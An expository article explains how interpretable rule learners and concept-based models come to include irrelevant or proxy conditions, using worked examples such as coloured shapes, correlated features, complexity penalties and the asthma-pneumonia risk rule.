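# Irrelevant inputs and shortcuts in interpretable rule learners

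## Rules, concepts and the meanings of "irrelevant"

A rule learner is a machine-learning method that takes labelled examples and returns rules of the form "if these conditions hold, predict this class". A condition is one test inside a rule, such as "colour is red". Doctors, courts and engineers are interested in such models because they can read the reasons for a prediction and dispute them. That only helps if the rule's conditions matter, and quite often some of them do not. Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, ran C4.5, a well-known decision-tree learner, on an artificial problem with three relevant and three irrelevant inputs. The resulting tree had 15 tests, five of them on irrelevant inputs, and an error rate of 24.3%. When C4.5 was given only the three relevant inputs, the error rate fell to 11.1%.

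In that problem, we know for certain which inputs are irrelevant because its designers wrote the formula for the label. With real data, "irrelevant" has several meanings, and a condition can be irrelevant in one sense but not in another. It may carry no information about the label, carry only information that other conditions already supply, have no effect on the model's output, or have no causal effect on the target.

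### The kinds of rule learner

A decision tree classifies an object by a series of tests, starting at the root. Each answer leads to another test or to a leaf, which gives the class. Suppose the label is 1 whenever inputs A0 and A1 are both 1, or B0 and B1 are both 1. A correct tree tests A0 and then A1, predicts 1 if both are 1, and otherwise tests B0 and B1. Each path from root to leaf is a rule, such as "if A0 = 1 and A1 = 1, predict 1". Most tree learners build the tree greedily, picking the test that looks best at each step. John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, ran ID3, an early tree learner, on this problem with two extra inputs, one random and one that matches the label 75% of the time. ID3 put the 75% input at the root and tested the random one further down.

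A rule list is a chain of rules that the model tries in order. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) gives one that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. It predicts "yes" for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three priors, then for anyone with more than three priors, and "no" for everybody else. The rule about more than three priors therefore applies only to people whom the earlier rules didn't match. Angelino and colleagues warn that their models are predictive, not causal, so "sex is male" is in the list only because it helps the prediction.

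The rules in a rule set have no order, and more than one can apply to the same input. In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) give a small invented example in which one rule predicts 1 for anybody with a salary and size 140, and another predicts 0 for anybody with size above 120 and weight below 85. A salaried person of size 140 and weight 70 satisfies both, so the model needs a way to choose between the two predictions. If no rule applies, a default rule supplies the class. A decision tree is the special case of a rule set in which exactly one rule applies to each input.

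Logic programs go beyond tables of inputs, because their rules can mention relations between things. The field that learns them is inductive logic programming. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, introduce it with four people, of whom only Alice is happy. From facts about who builds lego for a living and who enjoys lego, the learner returns:

happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A).

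A rule can define A as happy if A is a lego builder and enjoys lego. A similar program can define the last element of a list as the last element of the list's tail, which is hard to express in a table with fixed columns. Such programs can also contain useless conditions. *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) gives the example of a rule about a list A with the condition len(A,B), "A has length B", where B occurs nowhere else in the rule. Every list has a length, so the condition is always true and cannot distinguish one list from another.

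The most recent family consists of neural networks that output rules over concepts. A concept is a property with a human-readable name, such as "square", that a model computes from raw input and then reasons with. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its model with the concepts "soft", "round" and "yellow" and the rule that a fruit is a banana if it is yellow and not round. For every concept, one small network outputs whether the rule should contain the concept or its negation, and another outputs whether the concept belongs in the rule. "Soft" gets a relevance of zero, so the model replaces its truth value with 1, which doesn't change the result of an "and", and evaluates the rest with fuzzy logic. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) instead presents a network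 with AND, OR and NOT operations built in, so that its structure is a set of IF-THEN rules.

### Two stages: input to concepts, concepts to label

A concept-based model first predicts concepts from the input and then predicts the label from the concepts alone. Its prediction is ŷ = f(g(x)), where g turns an input x into a list of concept values and f turns those values into a label. The function f is the inference layer, which can be a linear layer, a tree or a set of rules.

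Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (*Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2020) built such models for knee x-rays and bird photographs. For the knees, g predicted ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and f turned them into an osteoarthritis grade. For the birds, g predicted 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and f used them to choose among 200 species. These models are appealing because a radiologist who thinks the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can overwrite that value and watch the grade change.

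There are three ways to train the two stages, and the choice affects what a concept means. One can train f on the true concept annotations and g separately, train g first and then fit f to g's predictions, or train both together, minimising the error on the label plus a weight λ times the error on the concepts. On the knee data, joint training did slightly better than a standard network with no concepts (a root mean square error of 0.418 against 0.441). On the bird data, it had an error rate of 19.9%, compared with about 24% for the two other schemes and 17.5% for the standard network. Koh and colleagues point out that joint training may modify the concepts to improve performance on the task. This also allows leakage, where a concept carries information beyond the property it is named after.

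Designers usually use a single linear layer for inference because a reader can then take each concept's importance from its weight, according to *LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025). But a linear layer cannot express "white fur or brown fur, but not both", the paper's description of an arctic fox. The LogicCBM model joins concepts in pairs, learns which of 16 logic gates suits each pair, and puts a linear layer on top. It reached 81.1% accuracy on the birds, against 75.2% for the ordinary linear version. Pairing the concepts at random worked as well as learning the pairs, so the presence of a pair in a formula is not evidence that the two concepts are related in the data. Only the learned gate and the weight on the pair can provide that evidence.

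### What makes a dependency a shortcut

A shortcut is a dependency that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task and fails when the data change. For example, in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons on images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. All of them work on new images made in the same way, so ordinary test accuracy can't be used to determine which one the network uses. When the researchers broke the link between position and class, accuracy fell to chance, which showed that the network had been using position.

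Whether an input is irrelevant depends on the intended task. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) call a correlation between an input and the target spurious when the input is not relevant to the task. They call it a shortcut when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Their running example is a classifier of waterbirds and landbirds that relies on the background. Water behind the bird is the wrong evidence if the task is to classify birds by their own features. If the task were to sort the same pictures by habitat, the background would be relevant and the plumage spurious. The data are the same in both cases, so no statistic computed from inputs and labels can determine which inputs are relevant.

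Even a perfect correlation can be spurious, according to Steinmann and colleagues. They distinguish correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds do spend more time near water) from those that sampling creates (only the waterbird photographer signed his pictures). Either kind can make an input a proxy, which predicts the label only because it is correlated with something that matters.

### Four ways of not mattering

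An input that carries no information about the label on its own may still be needed to predict it, so this lack of information is not a good reason to delete the input. Formally, if Y is the label and Xᵢ is the input, the condition is P(Y = y | Xᵢ = xᵢ) = P(Y = y) for all values. For example, suppose the label is 1 exactly when one of two fair coins shows heads and the other tails (an exclusive or, XOR). Knowing either coin alone leaves the probability that the label is 1 at one half, but knowing both determines the label.

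A stricter test requires that Xᵢ add nothing once all the other inputs are known. Both coins now count as informative. A patient's temperature in Fahrenheit may predict an infection very well by itself, but it counts as uninformative if the record also has the temperature in Celsius.

Whether a condition affects the model's output is a separate question from whether it predicts the label in the data. A condition is redundant if removing it from a rule changes none of the model's predictions. In an invented example from Siala and colleagues, one rule requires both a salary above zero and an age above 10, while the background facts include that only people aged 18 or over have a salary. Removing the age condition therefore changes nothing, however well age may predict the label. Formulas extracted from neural networks can also contain redundant conditions. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations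 of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) tabulates a network's outputs for combinations of concepts and joins the positive rows with "or". This can yield "person and nose, or not person and nose", which is equivalent to "nose". Finding such conditions in longer rules requires logical tests. For models that are not rules, it is more natural to speak of reliance, the extent to which the output changes when a given input or concept changes.

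Lastly, an input is causally irrelevant if changing it, with all else held fixed, would leave the true label unchanged. In *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, Wang, Jabbour and colleagues give the example of patients with mobility problems, who more often have their knees x-rayed on a particular type of mobile scanner. The scanner type then predicts arthritis, although changing the scanner would not change whether a patient has it.

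The scanner example also shows how much these senses of "irrelevant" can differ. Wang and colleagues consider a target Y = C + U, where C is a known medical concept and U an unknown one, and training data in which the shortcut S always equals C. S adds no information once C is known, and it has no causal effect on Y. But every predictor of the form (1 − t)C + U + tS fits the training data perfectly, for any number t. The solution with the smallest weights, a common way of choosing among equally good fits, has t = 0.5. This model gives S and C equal weight, so its predictions are wrong whenever S and C differ.

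People are most likely to confuse effects inside the model with effects in the world, because the word "intervention" is used for both. Koh and colleagues are explicit that they change the predicted value of a concept and look at the model's prediction. They do not claim that changing the concept in the patient would change the disease. Their example is swelling, which may correlate closely with arthritis without causing it. Correcting a wrong value for "swelling" in the model can make the predicted grade more accurate, but inducing swelling in a healthy knee would not cause arthritis.

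### Strong and weak relevance

The statistical senses have a standard formal treatment, due to John and colleagues. Let Sᵢ be the set of all inputs except Xᵢ. The input Xᵢ is strongly relevant if there are values xᵢ, y and sᵢ, with P(Xᵢ = xᵢ, Sᵢ = sᵢ) > 0, such that

P(Y = y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, Sᵢ = sᵢ) ≠ P(Y = y | Sᵢ = sᵢ).

An input is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but the same inequality holds when Sᵢ is replaced by some subset S′ᵢ of the other inputs, with values s′ᵢ. All other inputs are irrelevant. Removing a strongly relevant input always lowers the accuracy of an ideal classifier that knows the true probabilities, while removing a weakly relevant one lowers it only if certain other inputs are also missing.

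If temperature is the only thing in the record that predicts the label, neither Celsius nor Fahrenheit is strongly relevant under this definition, because once one is known, the other changes no probability. Both are weakly relevant, because either one changes the probability of infection when S′ᵢ is the empty set. A learner can therefore drop either one without losing information, but not both. The definition does not distinguish between them, so the choice depends on details of the learner, such as a preference for short rules, the order of the columns or random tie-breaking. This is true even if one copy is the property that matters and the other only tracks it.

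John and colleagues use an example with five yes-or-no inputs, where X₄ is the negation of X₂, X₅ is the negation of X₃, and the label is X₁ XOR X₂. X₁ is strongly relevant, X₂ and X₄ are weakly relevant, and X₃ and X₅ are irrelevant. Earlier definitions gave odd results here. Under one, none of the five inputs was relevant, and under another, all were. Two algorithms of the time keep different inputs, and both are correct because they are designed for different purposes. FOCUS is designed to find the smallest set of inputs that determines the label, so it keeps X₁ and either X₂ or X₄. Relief is designed to find every relevant input, so it keeps X₁, X₂ and X₄.

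Copies of this kind are more common than the example suggests. If a colour can take four values and the data encode it as four yes-or-no inputs, each input can be worked out from the other three, so none is strongly relevant. A rule condition such as "colour is red" often tests one of these inputs.

Relevance in this sense still does not determine which inputs a good rule should contain. Kohavi and John take three fair yes-or-no inputs and the label "(X₁ and X₂) or X₃". All three inputs are relevant. A learner limited to a single conjunction does best with X₃ alone, which is right 87.5% of the time, and adding any other condition lowers its accuracy.

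### Squares and circles

A small example shows how the senses of "irrelevant" differ. A dataset contains 1,000 objects, of which 500 are squares with label 1 and 500 are circles with label 0. The intended task is to tell squares from circles. Colour is correlated with shape, since 95% of the squares and 5% of the circles are red. This makes 475 red squares, 25 squares of other colours, 25 red circles and 475 circles of other colours. Size is independent of the label and all other features.

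A concept-based model gets the output of a detector for "square" instead of the shape itself. This detector is wrong on 10% of objects, independently of colour and equally often for squares and circles. The model's detector for "red" is never wrong.

Size is irrelevant in both statistical senses. It is also causally irrelevant, because enlarging a circle does not make it a square. "Red" is causally irrelevant too, because a circle painted red is still a circle with label 0. It is also a proxy, and a model that uses it has taken a shortcut. But "red" is informative about the label, and it remains informative when the square detector's output is known, because the detector makes mistakes. "Red" is strongly relevant among the inputs that the inference layer receives. If the true shape were added to those inputs, "red" would become weakly relevant, even though the objects and their colours would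 be the same.

| Input | Informative on its own | Adds information given the other two inputs | Adds information given the true shape | Changing the property in the object changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Square", as detected | yes | yes | no | yes |
| "Red", as detected | yes | yes | no | no |
| Size | no | no | no | no |

The table has no column for effect on the model's output, because that depends on the trained model. For example, the rule "if square and large, predict 1" would give size an effect that the data don't justify. "Square" and "red" have the same entries in every statistical column and differ only in the causal one, so a learner that sees only the detectors' outputs and the labels has no basis for treating "red" rather than "square" as the shortcut.

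## How correlated inputs replace the one that matters

In the squares-and-circles data, "red" predicts the label better than "square", even though shape defines the label. Colour fails to match the label on 5% of objects, while the shape detector's output fails to match it on 10%.

### Why the tree tests colour first

A greedy tree learner picks the test that most reduces uncertainty about the label. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of objects in each class. Entropy is 1 bit when two classes are equally common and 0 when every object belongs to the same class. The information gain of a test X is the entropy of the label Y before the split minus the average entropy after it:

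Gain(X) = H(Y) − Σₓ P(X = x) H(Y | X = x)

The learner calculates the gain of each candidate split and keeps the one with the highest gain so far. *Interpretable and Accurate Hybrid Decision Trees with Selective Case-Based Splits* (2026) uses the same loop for trees that can also split on an object's distance from a stored case.

Half of the 1,000 objects have label 1, so the entropy starts at 1 bit. Of the 500 red objects, 475 have label 1 and 25 have label 0, which gives an entropy of 0.29 bits. The other 500 objects have the reverse split, so the gain for "red" is about 0.71 bits. The detector outputs "square" for 450 squares and 50 circles, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits and a gain of about 0.53 bits. Size has a gain of zero. Colour has the largest gain, so the tree tests it at the root.

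CART, another common tree learner, would also start with colour, although it uses Gini impurity instead of entropy. It chooses the split that reduces impurity the most, as *Model-Agnostic Dynamic Feature Selection with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes. With two classes, the impurity is 2p(1 − p), which starts at 0.5 here. A split on colour reduces it to 0.095, while a split on detected shape reduces it only to 0.18.

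Information gain is the mutual information between a test and the label, and it does not measure causation. *FiLoRA* (2026), which proposes a way to control which features a neural network relies on, ranked groups of features by their mutual information with the label in several datasets. The ranking was not enough to distinguish task features from spurious ones. The classes were also almost as easy to separate using only the spurious features as using only the task features.

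Once the tree has split on colour, it can still test shape. The two detectors divide the objects into four groups, with these average counts:

| Colour | Shape detector | Squares (label 1) | Circles (label 0) | Share with label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | square | 427.5 | 2.5 | 99.4% |
| red | not square | 47.5 | 22.5 | 67.9% |
| not red | square | 22.5 | 47.5 | 32.1% |
| not red | not square | 2.5 | 427.5 | 0.6% |

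The detectors disagree in the two middle rows, and in both rows the colour detector is right about 68% of the time and the shape detector about 32%. The best guess is therefore 1 for a red object and 0 for any other, whatever the shape detector outputs. This rule, "if red, predict 1", is the most accurate classifier that can be built from the two outputs, and it is right 95% of the time. Requiring both conditions, "if red and square, predict 1", lowers the accuracy to 92.5%.

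The classifier no longer uses the causal concept, although shape still carries information about the label. A second split on shape would gain another 0.12 bits, because a red object is more likely to be a square when the detector also classifies it as one. A model that outputs probabilities would use this information. In a model that outputs only a class, the "square" test is now redundant, so pruning tests that change no prediction will remove the only test with a causal connection to the label.

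### When colour stops tracking shape

The colour rule remains 95% accurate on new objects from the same source. Suppose instead the new objects come from a factory that paints half of its objects red, regardless of shape. The label still depends on shape alone, and the detector is as good as before.

| Rule for predicting 1 | 95% of squares and 5% of circles are red | Half of each are red | 5% of squares and 95% of circles are red |
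|---|---|---|---|
| red | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| detected as square | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| red and detected as square | 92.5% | 70% | 47.5% |

After the change, the rule with both conditions does better than colour alone but still much worse than shape alone. Adding the right concept to a rule therefore doesn't fully correct for the wrong one.

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, measured a similar drop on a problem where some information is provably irrelevant. Their models predict how likely one optimisation algorithm is to beat another at finding the lowest point of a function. Both algorithms use only the order of the function's values, so stretching the values without changing their order doesn't affect which algorithm wins, but it changes many of the summary features the models use to make predictions.

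A model with all the features had an R² of 0.85 (1 is a perfect prediction) on the original test functions. Its R² fell to 0.23 on the stretched functions, even though the correct answers were the same. A model restricted to features that stretching cannot change scored 0.45 on both sets.

Tanaka and colleagues also calculated the features from the ranks of the values, which stretching doesn't change. A model with only these features still had an R² of 0.66 after stretching. A model given both the rank-based and the value-based features scored at most 0.25 on the stretched functions. Supplying the robust inputs wasn't enough, because the value-based ones were also available and helped in training. Ordinary test accuracy would have misled a developer, since the rank-based features scored lowest on the original functions.

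### A better shape detector

Now suppose the shape detector is wrong on 2% of objects instead of 10%. Its gain rises to 0.86 bits, so the tree tests shape first. Colour and shape disagree on 68 of the 1,000 objects, and shape is right on 49 of these (72%). The best prediction now follows the shape detector in all four groups and is right 98% of the time.

Colour can still appear in the tree. Among the objects detected as squares, almost all the red ones are squares, but only 72% of the others are. Splitting on colour reduces the remaining entropy from 0.14 to 0.07 bits, so a learner that accepts any reduction will make the split. The printed rules are then "if square and red, predict 1" and "if square and not red, predict 1". Both predict 1, so the colour condition has no effect on the prediction.

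The general rule is simple. Let ε be the detector's error rate and δ the share of objects whose colour disagrees with their label, with the two kinds of error independent. When colour and detected shape disagree, the odds that colour is right are

ε(1 − δ) : δ(1 − ε).

Colour wins whenever ε is greater than δ, so here the dividing line is a detector error of 5%.

| Detector error | Gain for "square" (bits) | Colour right when the two disagree | Further gain from colour after "square" (bits) | Part played by colour |
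|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 68% | 0.30 | replaces shape |
| 5% | 0.71 | 50% | 0.17 | tied with shape |
| 2% | 0.86 | 28% | 0.07 | accompanies shape |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0% | 0.00 | none |

The accuracy of concept detection therefore determines whether a proxy replaces the cause or only accompanies it. Designers of concept-based models tend to look for spurious rules in the inference layer, but here that layer's rule is the best available given a poorly detected concept. Reducing the shape detector's error from 10% to 2% removes colour's influence on the predictions without any change to the rule learner or to the colours in the data.

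Much research on spurious correlations starts from the case in the last row of the table. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes this setting, in which the core features determine the training label perfectly and the spurious features only imperfectly, as one of the most canonical. If a model relies on the spurious feature here, the cause must be how it learns, because the core features are enough to predict every training label. When the concept is noisy, they are not enough, and using the spurious feature can improve the model's fit to the data.

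More data won't help with this, because the 68% in the table is a property of the population and a larger sample only estimates it more precisely. Suppose the shape detector's error is 6% and colour's is 5%. In a random sample of 1,000 objects, the detector would by luck make fewer errors than colour about one time in six. With 10,000 objects, this would happen about once in a thousand samples, so the learner would be even more likely to choose colour.

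A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a similar result for regression. Its target is 2U + Z plus noise. One input measures U imperfectly, and the other tracks Z in the first environment and −Z in the second. When a model was fitted to both inputs in the first environment, its error in the second was about 18 times its training error, with little change across sample sizes. The simulation is harsher than the coloured shapes in one respect, because Z affects the target and the model can observe it only through the second input.

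### Exact and near duplicates

At a detector error of 5%, "red" and "square" have equal gains on average but different values for some objects. Two inputs are tied more strictly when they have the same value in every training example. If all squares were red, no circles were red, and the shape detector never made a mistake, both inputs would have a gain of exactly 1 bit, and splitting on either would reduce the other's gain to zero.

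As with the Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures, the choice between the copies then depends only on details of the learner. In a tree learner, it depends on how the software breaks ties or randomises its choices, as Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) point out in *Null importance*. For example, a program that replaces its current best split only when it finds a strictly higher gain will keep whichever column comes first. Swapping the columns would then turn "if square" into "if red". The two rules would be equally accurate in training and on any test set where the copies still agree, but would give different answers for a red circle.

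More data of the same kind cannot break an exact tie between two rules, because each new red square or circle of another colour fits both. Breaking the tie requires different evidence, such as an object on which the two inputs disagree or prior knowledge of which input matters. Wang and colleagues use prior knowledge for linear models. They penalise inputs less if experts have identified them as relevant, and prove that a perfectly correlated shortcut then gets a weight of zero, provided that the experts' list is right and the unknown causes are not perfectly correlated with the known ones.

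When a learner picks one of two equally predictive inputs, its choice is also not evidence that the other lacks causal influence. Raskutti and colleagues give the example of a chain in which X determines M and M determines Y. Once M is known, X adds nothing to the prediction of Y, so a learner can drop X, but changing X would still change M and therefore Y.

Real inputs are more often near copies than exact copies, and chance variation in the sample then determines which one a learner picks, as tie-breaking does for exact copies. Several recent studies have measured this effect, though most look at how much importance an ensemble of trees gives to each input rather than at the conditions in a single tree or rule list. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained boosted trees, in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, on 20 artificial inputs in four groups of five, and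 ranked the inputs with SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the inputs. With a correlation of 0.9 within groups, two models trained with different random seeds ranked a pair of inputs from the same group in opposite orders 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. For inputs from different groups, the figure was below 2%.

The same happened in a well-known set of breast-cancer measurements, where the largest perimeter and the largest area have a correlation of 0.98. Their order flipped in 48% of pairs of seeds. Two people reading models trained with different seeds might therefore disagree about whether area or perimeter matters more.

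Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that boosting amplifies the initial accident, because whichever correlated input the first tree uses has an advantage in all later ones. Suppose A and B are near copies and the first tree splits on A. This removes most of the error that either could explain, but a further split on A reduces the remaining error slightly more than a split on B would. Over thousands of trees, the importance accumulates on A. To test this, Caraker and colleagues built a group of five inputs with equal true importance and varied the number of trees. Importance became steadily more concentrated on one input as they added trees to a single model, but the concentration stayed flat when they averaged separate models with the same total number of trees.

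Averaging makes the rankings much more repeatable. On the breast-cancer data, Caraker and colleagues' score for the stability of the ranking rose from 0.376 to 0.925. *The Attribution Impossibility* tests the same averaging method, so it may not be independent evidence. In that paper, the flip rate on the breast-cancer data stayed around 45% with up to ten models, then fell to 30% with 25 models and to zero with 50. But a repeatable ranking doesn't necessarily identify causes. The method is meant to divide credit evenly within a correlated group, and Caraker and colleagues warn that their accuracy score for artificial data measures agreement with this chosen division. If the group consists of a cause and its proxy, an even division gives the proxy half the credit.

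Other methods choose which inputs to keep before learning any rules. *TangledFeatures* (2025) groups highly correlated inputs and keeps one representative of each group. It applies this method to predicting angles in a molecule from distances between atoms. To pick the representatives, it trains many random forests, each with one randomly chosen input from every group, and averages the importance scores. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but the choice still depends on predictive value, so in a group containing "red" and a poor shape detector, the method would tend to keep "red".

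One can also keep all the copies. *Novel GPU Boruta algorithms for feature selection from high-dimensional data* (2026) tested Boruta, a method designed to find every relevant input, on artificial data with ten important inputs and noisy copies of five of them. Boruta kept all ten and the five copies. A variant based on tree importance missed one important input and kept some inputs that were not copies of it. Keeping everything avoids discarding the cause, but the rule learner then has to choose between the cause and its proxy.

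### What penalties on complexity do

Designers often try to remove unneeded conditions by penalising every condition a rule uses. A learner might minimise its error rate plus λ times the number of conditions in its rules, where λ is a small positive number. Whether this works for the coloured shapes depends on the detector.

With a detector error of 2%, "if square, predict 1" has a penalized loss of 0.02 + λ. Adding a test on colour doesn't reduce the error and adds another λ, so the penalty removes the test. With a detector error of 10%, the loss is 0.10 + λ for "if square" and 0.05 + λ for "if red". Both rules have one condition and so the same penalty, and the learner chooses "red" for every value of λ. A length penalty can therefore remove a proxy from a rule that also tests the cause, but it can't restore a cause that the proxy has replaced. Limiting the number of inputs has the same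 effect, because a learner allowed only one input will choose the more predictive one.

A preference for short rules can favour the proxy even when the cause is measured more accurately. Suppose the model has no concept "square" and must combine three conditions, four sides, equal sides and right angles, which together are wrong on only 2% of objects. This rule has a penalised error of 0.02 + 3λ, compared with 0.05 + λ for "red". For any λ above 0.015, "red" has the lower penalised error, although it makes more than twice as many errors. Proxies often have this advantage because a single recorded fact, such as the type of scanner, can replace a complicated judgement about an image.

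Something similar happens in models that don't count conditions. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) gives the example of a model that may neglect a boat because the blue background offers an easier way to reduce training error. In a purely mathematical example from Raskutti and colleagues, the target is X₁², and a second input, X₂, also equals X₁². X₂ adds no information to X₁, but a linear model can't predict the target correctly without it because the model can't square X₁. The form of a model therefore affects which of two overlapping inputs it uses, regardless of what they mean.

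In many concept-based models, the inference layer is linear and the usual penalties apply to its weights. An L1 penalty adds up their absolute values and tends to set many of them to zero, while an L2 penalty adds up their squares. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, consider a cause U and a shortcut S that are perfectly correlated. The L1 solution may then give the full weight to U and none to S, or the reverse. As in the earlier example from Wang and colleagues, where the cause and the shortcut were equal, any division of the weight between them fits the data. The L1 penalty is the same for every division without negative weights, so it makes the layer easier to read but doesn't favor the cause.

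L1 can also favour a shortcut that summarises several causes. Hong and colleagues consider a shortcut S = aC + bU, where C is a known concept and U an unknown one. If a and b are positive, L1 eliminates the shortcut only when a + b is at most 1. Suppose the target and the shortcut both equal C + U. Using the two causes takes two weights of 1, for a penalty of 2, while using the shortcut takes one weight of 1, for a penalty of 1. Rescaling doesn't remove the problem. If C and U are independent and all three inputs have variance 1, the shortcut needs a weight of about 1.41, so its penalty is still less than 2.

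An L2 penalty spreads weight over correlated inputs instead of selecting one. Hong and colleagues point out that this also shrinks the weights of real causes. L2 can increase the weight on a shortcut, although they claim it never does. Suppose the target equals U and the shortcut's correlation with U is 0.9, with both variances equal to 1. With plenty of data and no penalty, the shortcut gets a weight of zero. If the learner adds 0.1 times the sum of squared weights to the mean squared error, U gets about 0.73 and the shortcut about 0.22. The proof shows that the penalty shrinks certain combinations of the weights, but an individual weight can still grow. L1 would do better in this example because it would leave the shortcut's weight at zero.

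These penalties favor shorter rules or smaller weights without using any information about what an input means. They therefore help when the cause gives a simpler rule than the proxy, and do harm when the proxy gives the simpler one. Hong and colleagues also examine penalties that use such information by penalizing inputs less when they are more likely to be causes, but a wrong estimate of the causal effects can still lead the model to rely on the shortcut.

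### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known rule of this kind comes from a project in the mid-1990s on the care of patients with pneumonia. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe it. The aim was to predict each patient's probability of dying, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random one who survived.)

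The researchers also tried a rule learner, which was less accurate but readable. It produced the rule

HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x),

meaning that patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die of pneumonia. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a first-hand account on the website of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the team took the rule to the doctors at its next meeting. The doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, but thought that the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma who came in with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and this treatment was so effective that fewer of them died than of other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

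The rule therefore reflected a real pattern in the data, and other kinds of model learned it too. Logistic regression also gave asthma a negative weight, and about 20 years later Caruana and colleagues found the same pattern with an additive model, which sums a separate risk curve for each input and a few pairs of inputs. They trained and tested it on 14,199 patients with 46 recorded features. None of the features recorded whether a patient had received intensive care, so asthma served as a proxy for that treatment.

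Unlike the colour of a shape, which has no effect on whether it is a square, asthma is causally relevant because it makes pneumonia more dangerous. The rule has the direction of that effect wrong for the decision at hand. An ordinary test set wouldn't reveal the error either, because the patients in it had received the same special care.

Suppose that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die if they were sent home, but only 5% die in intensive care, and that 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. If every asthma patient goes to intensive care, the records show death rates of 5% with asthma and 10% without. The rule "asthma lowers risk" is then accurate for patients who receive the usual care. But if a hospital used the rule to send asthma patients home, their death rate would rise from 5% to 20%.

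An insurer forecasting deaths under existing practice needs the probability of death given asthma and the usual care. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs the probability of death if that patient is sent home. Caruana (2022) makes this distinction for the pneumonia model in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*. He considers the model good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

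More records from the same hospitals wouldn't answer the doctor's question. According to Raskutti and colleagues, an association can be read as a causal effect when the input's values are assigned at random and every value of interest occurs in the data. The decision to admit meets neither condition. Doctors chose the treatment because of the asthma, and in the invented example they sent no asthma patient home. Caruana and colleagues note that randomising care to obtain better data would usually be unethical.

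The project went ahead with logistic regression instead of the neural networks. The researchers were sure the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it. But they worried about patterns they couldn't see. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive especially aggressive treatment, and a network could have learned, without anybody noticing, that pregnancy lowers risk. In the logistic regression, they could find the asthma weight and change it from negative to zero or positive.

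The later additive model gave some support to this worry because it also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, two patterns the earlier study had not recognised. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same explanation, earlier and more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it and recommended further investigation before changing either term. That requires knowledge of how hospitals treat these patients, which can't be read from the model.

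## How chance puts meaningless conditions into rules

Some conditions match the label only in the training sample, by luck. They get into rules because a learner tries many conditions and keeps the one that fits best. Unlike these conditions, the proxies described so far predict the label in the whole population, so more data doesn't remove them.

Suppose a learner has ten training examples and an input that is a fair coin flip, unrelated to the label. The input matches all ten labels with probability 1/1,024. A rule can also use the reverse ("if tails, predict 1"), so the input separates the two classes perfectly with probability 1/512. But with 1,000 such independent inputs, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (511/512)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.86. The learner then has a rule that makes no training errors but is right half the time on new examples.

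Allowing longer rules adds many more candidates. Each of the 1,000 inputs gives two conditions, heads or tails, so there are almost two million ways to join two conditions on different inputs with "and". If five of the ten examples have label 1, the probability that a given pair holds on those five and fails on the others is (1/4)⁵ × (3/4)⁵, or about 0.00023. On average, about 460 two-condition rules fit the data perfectly, compared with about two one-condition rules.

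### Why deep leaves are most exposed

Luck of this kind depends heavily on the number of examples. For 1,000 coin-flip inputs, the figures are:

| Examples | Typical training accuracy of the best input | Average number of inputs that separate the classes perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 55% | almost 0 |
| 100 | 67% | almost 0 |
| 20 | 85% | 0.002 |
| 10 | 100% | 2 |

A decision tree moves down this table as it grows, because each split leaves fewer examples per node. If it divides 1,000 examples evenly, each node has 125 after three levels of splits and about eight after seven. There are then 128 nodes, and the learner searches all the inputs again at each one. At a node with eight examples, about eight of the 1,000 random inputs separate the classes perfectly.

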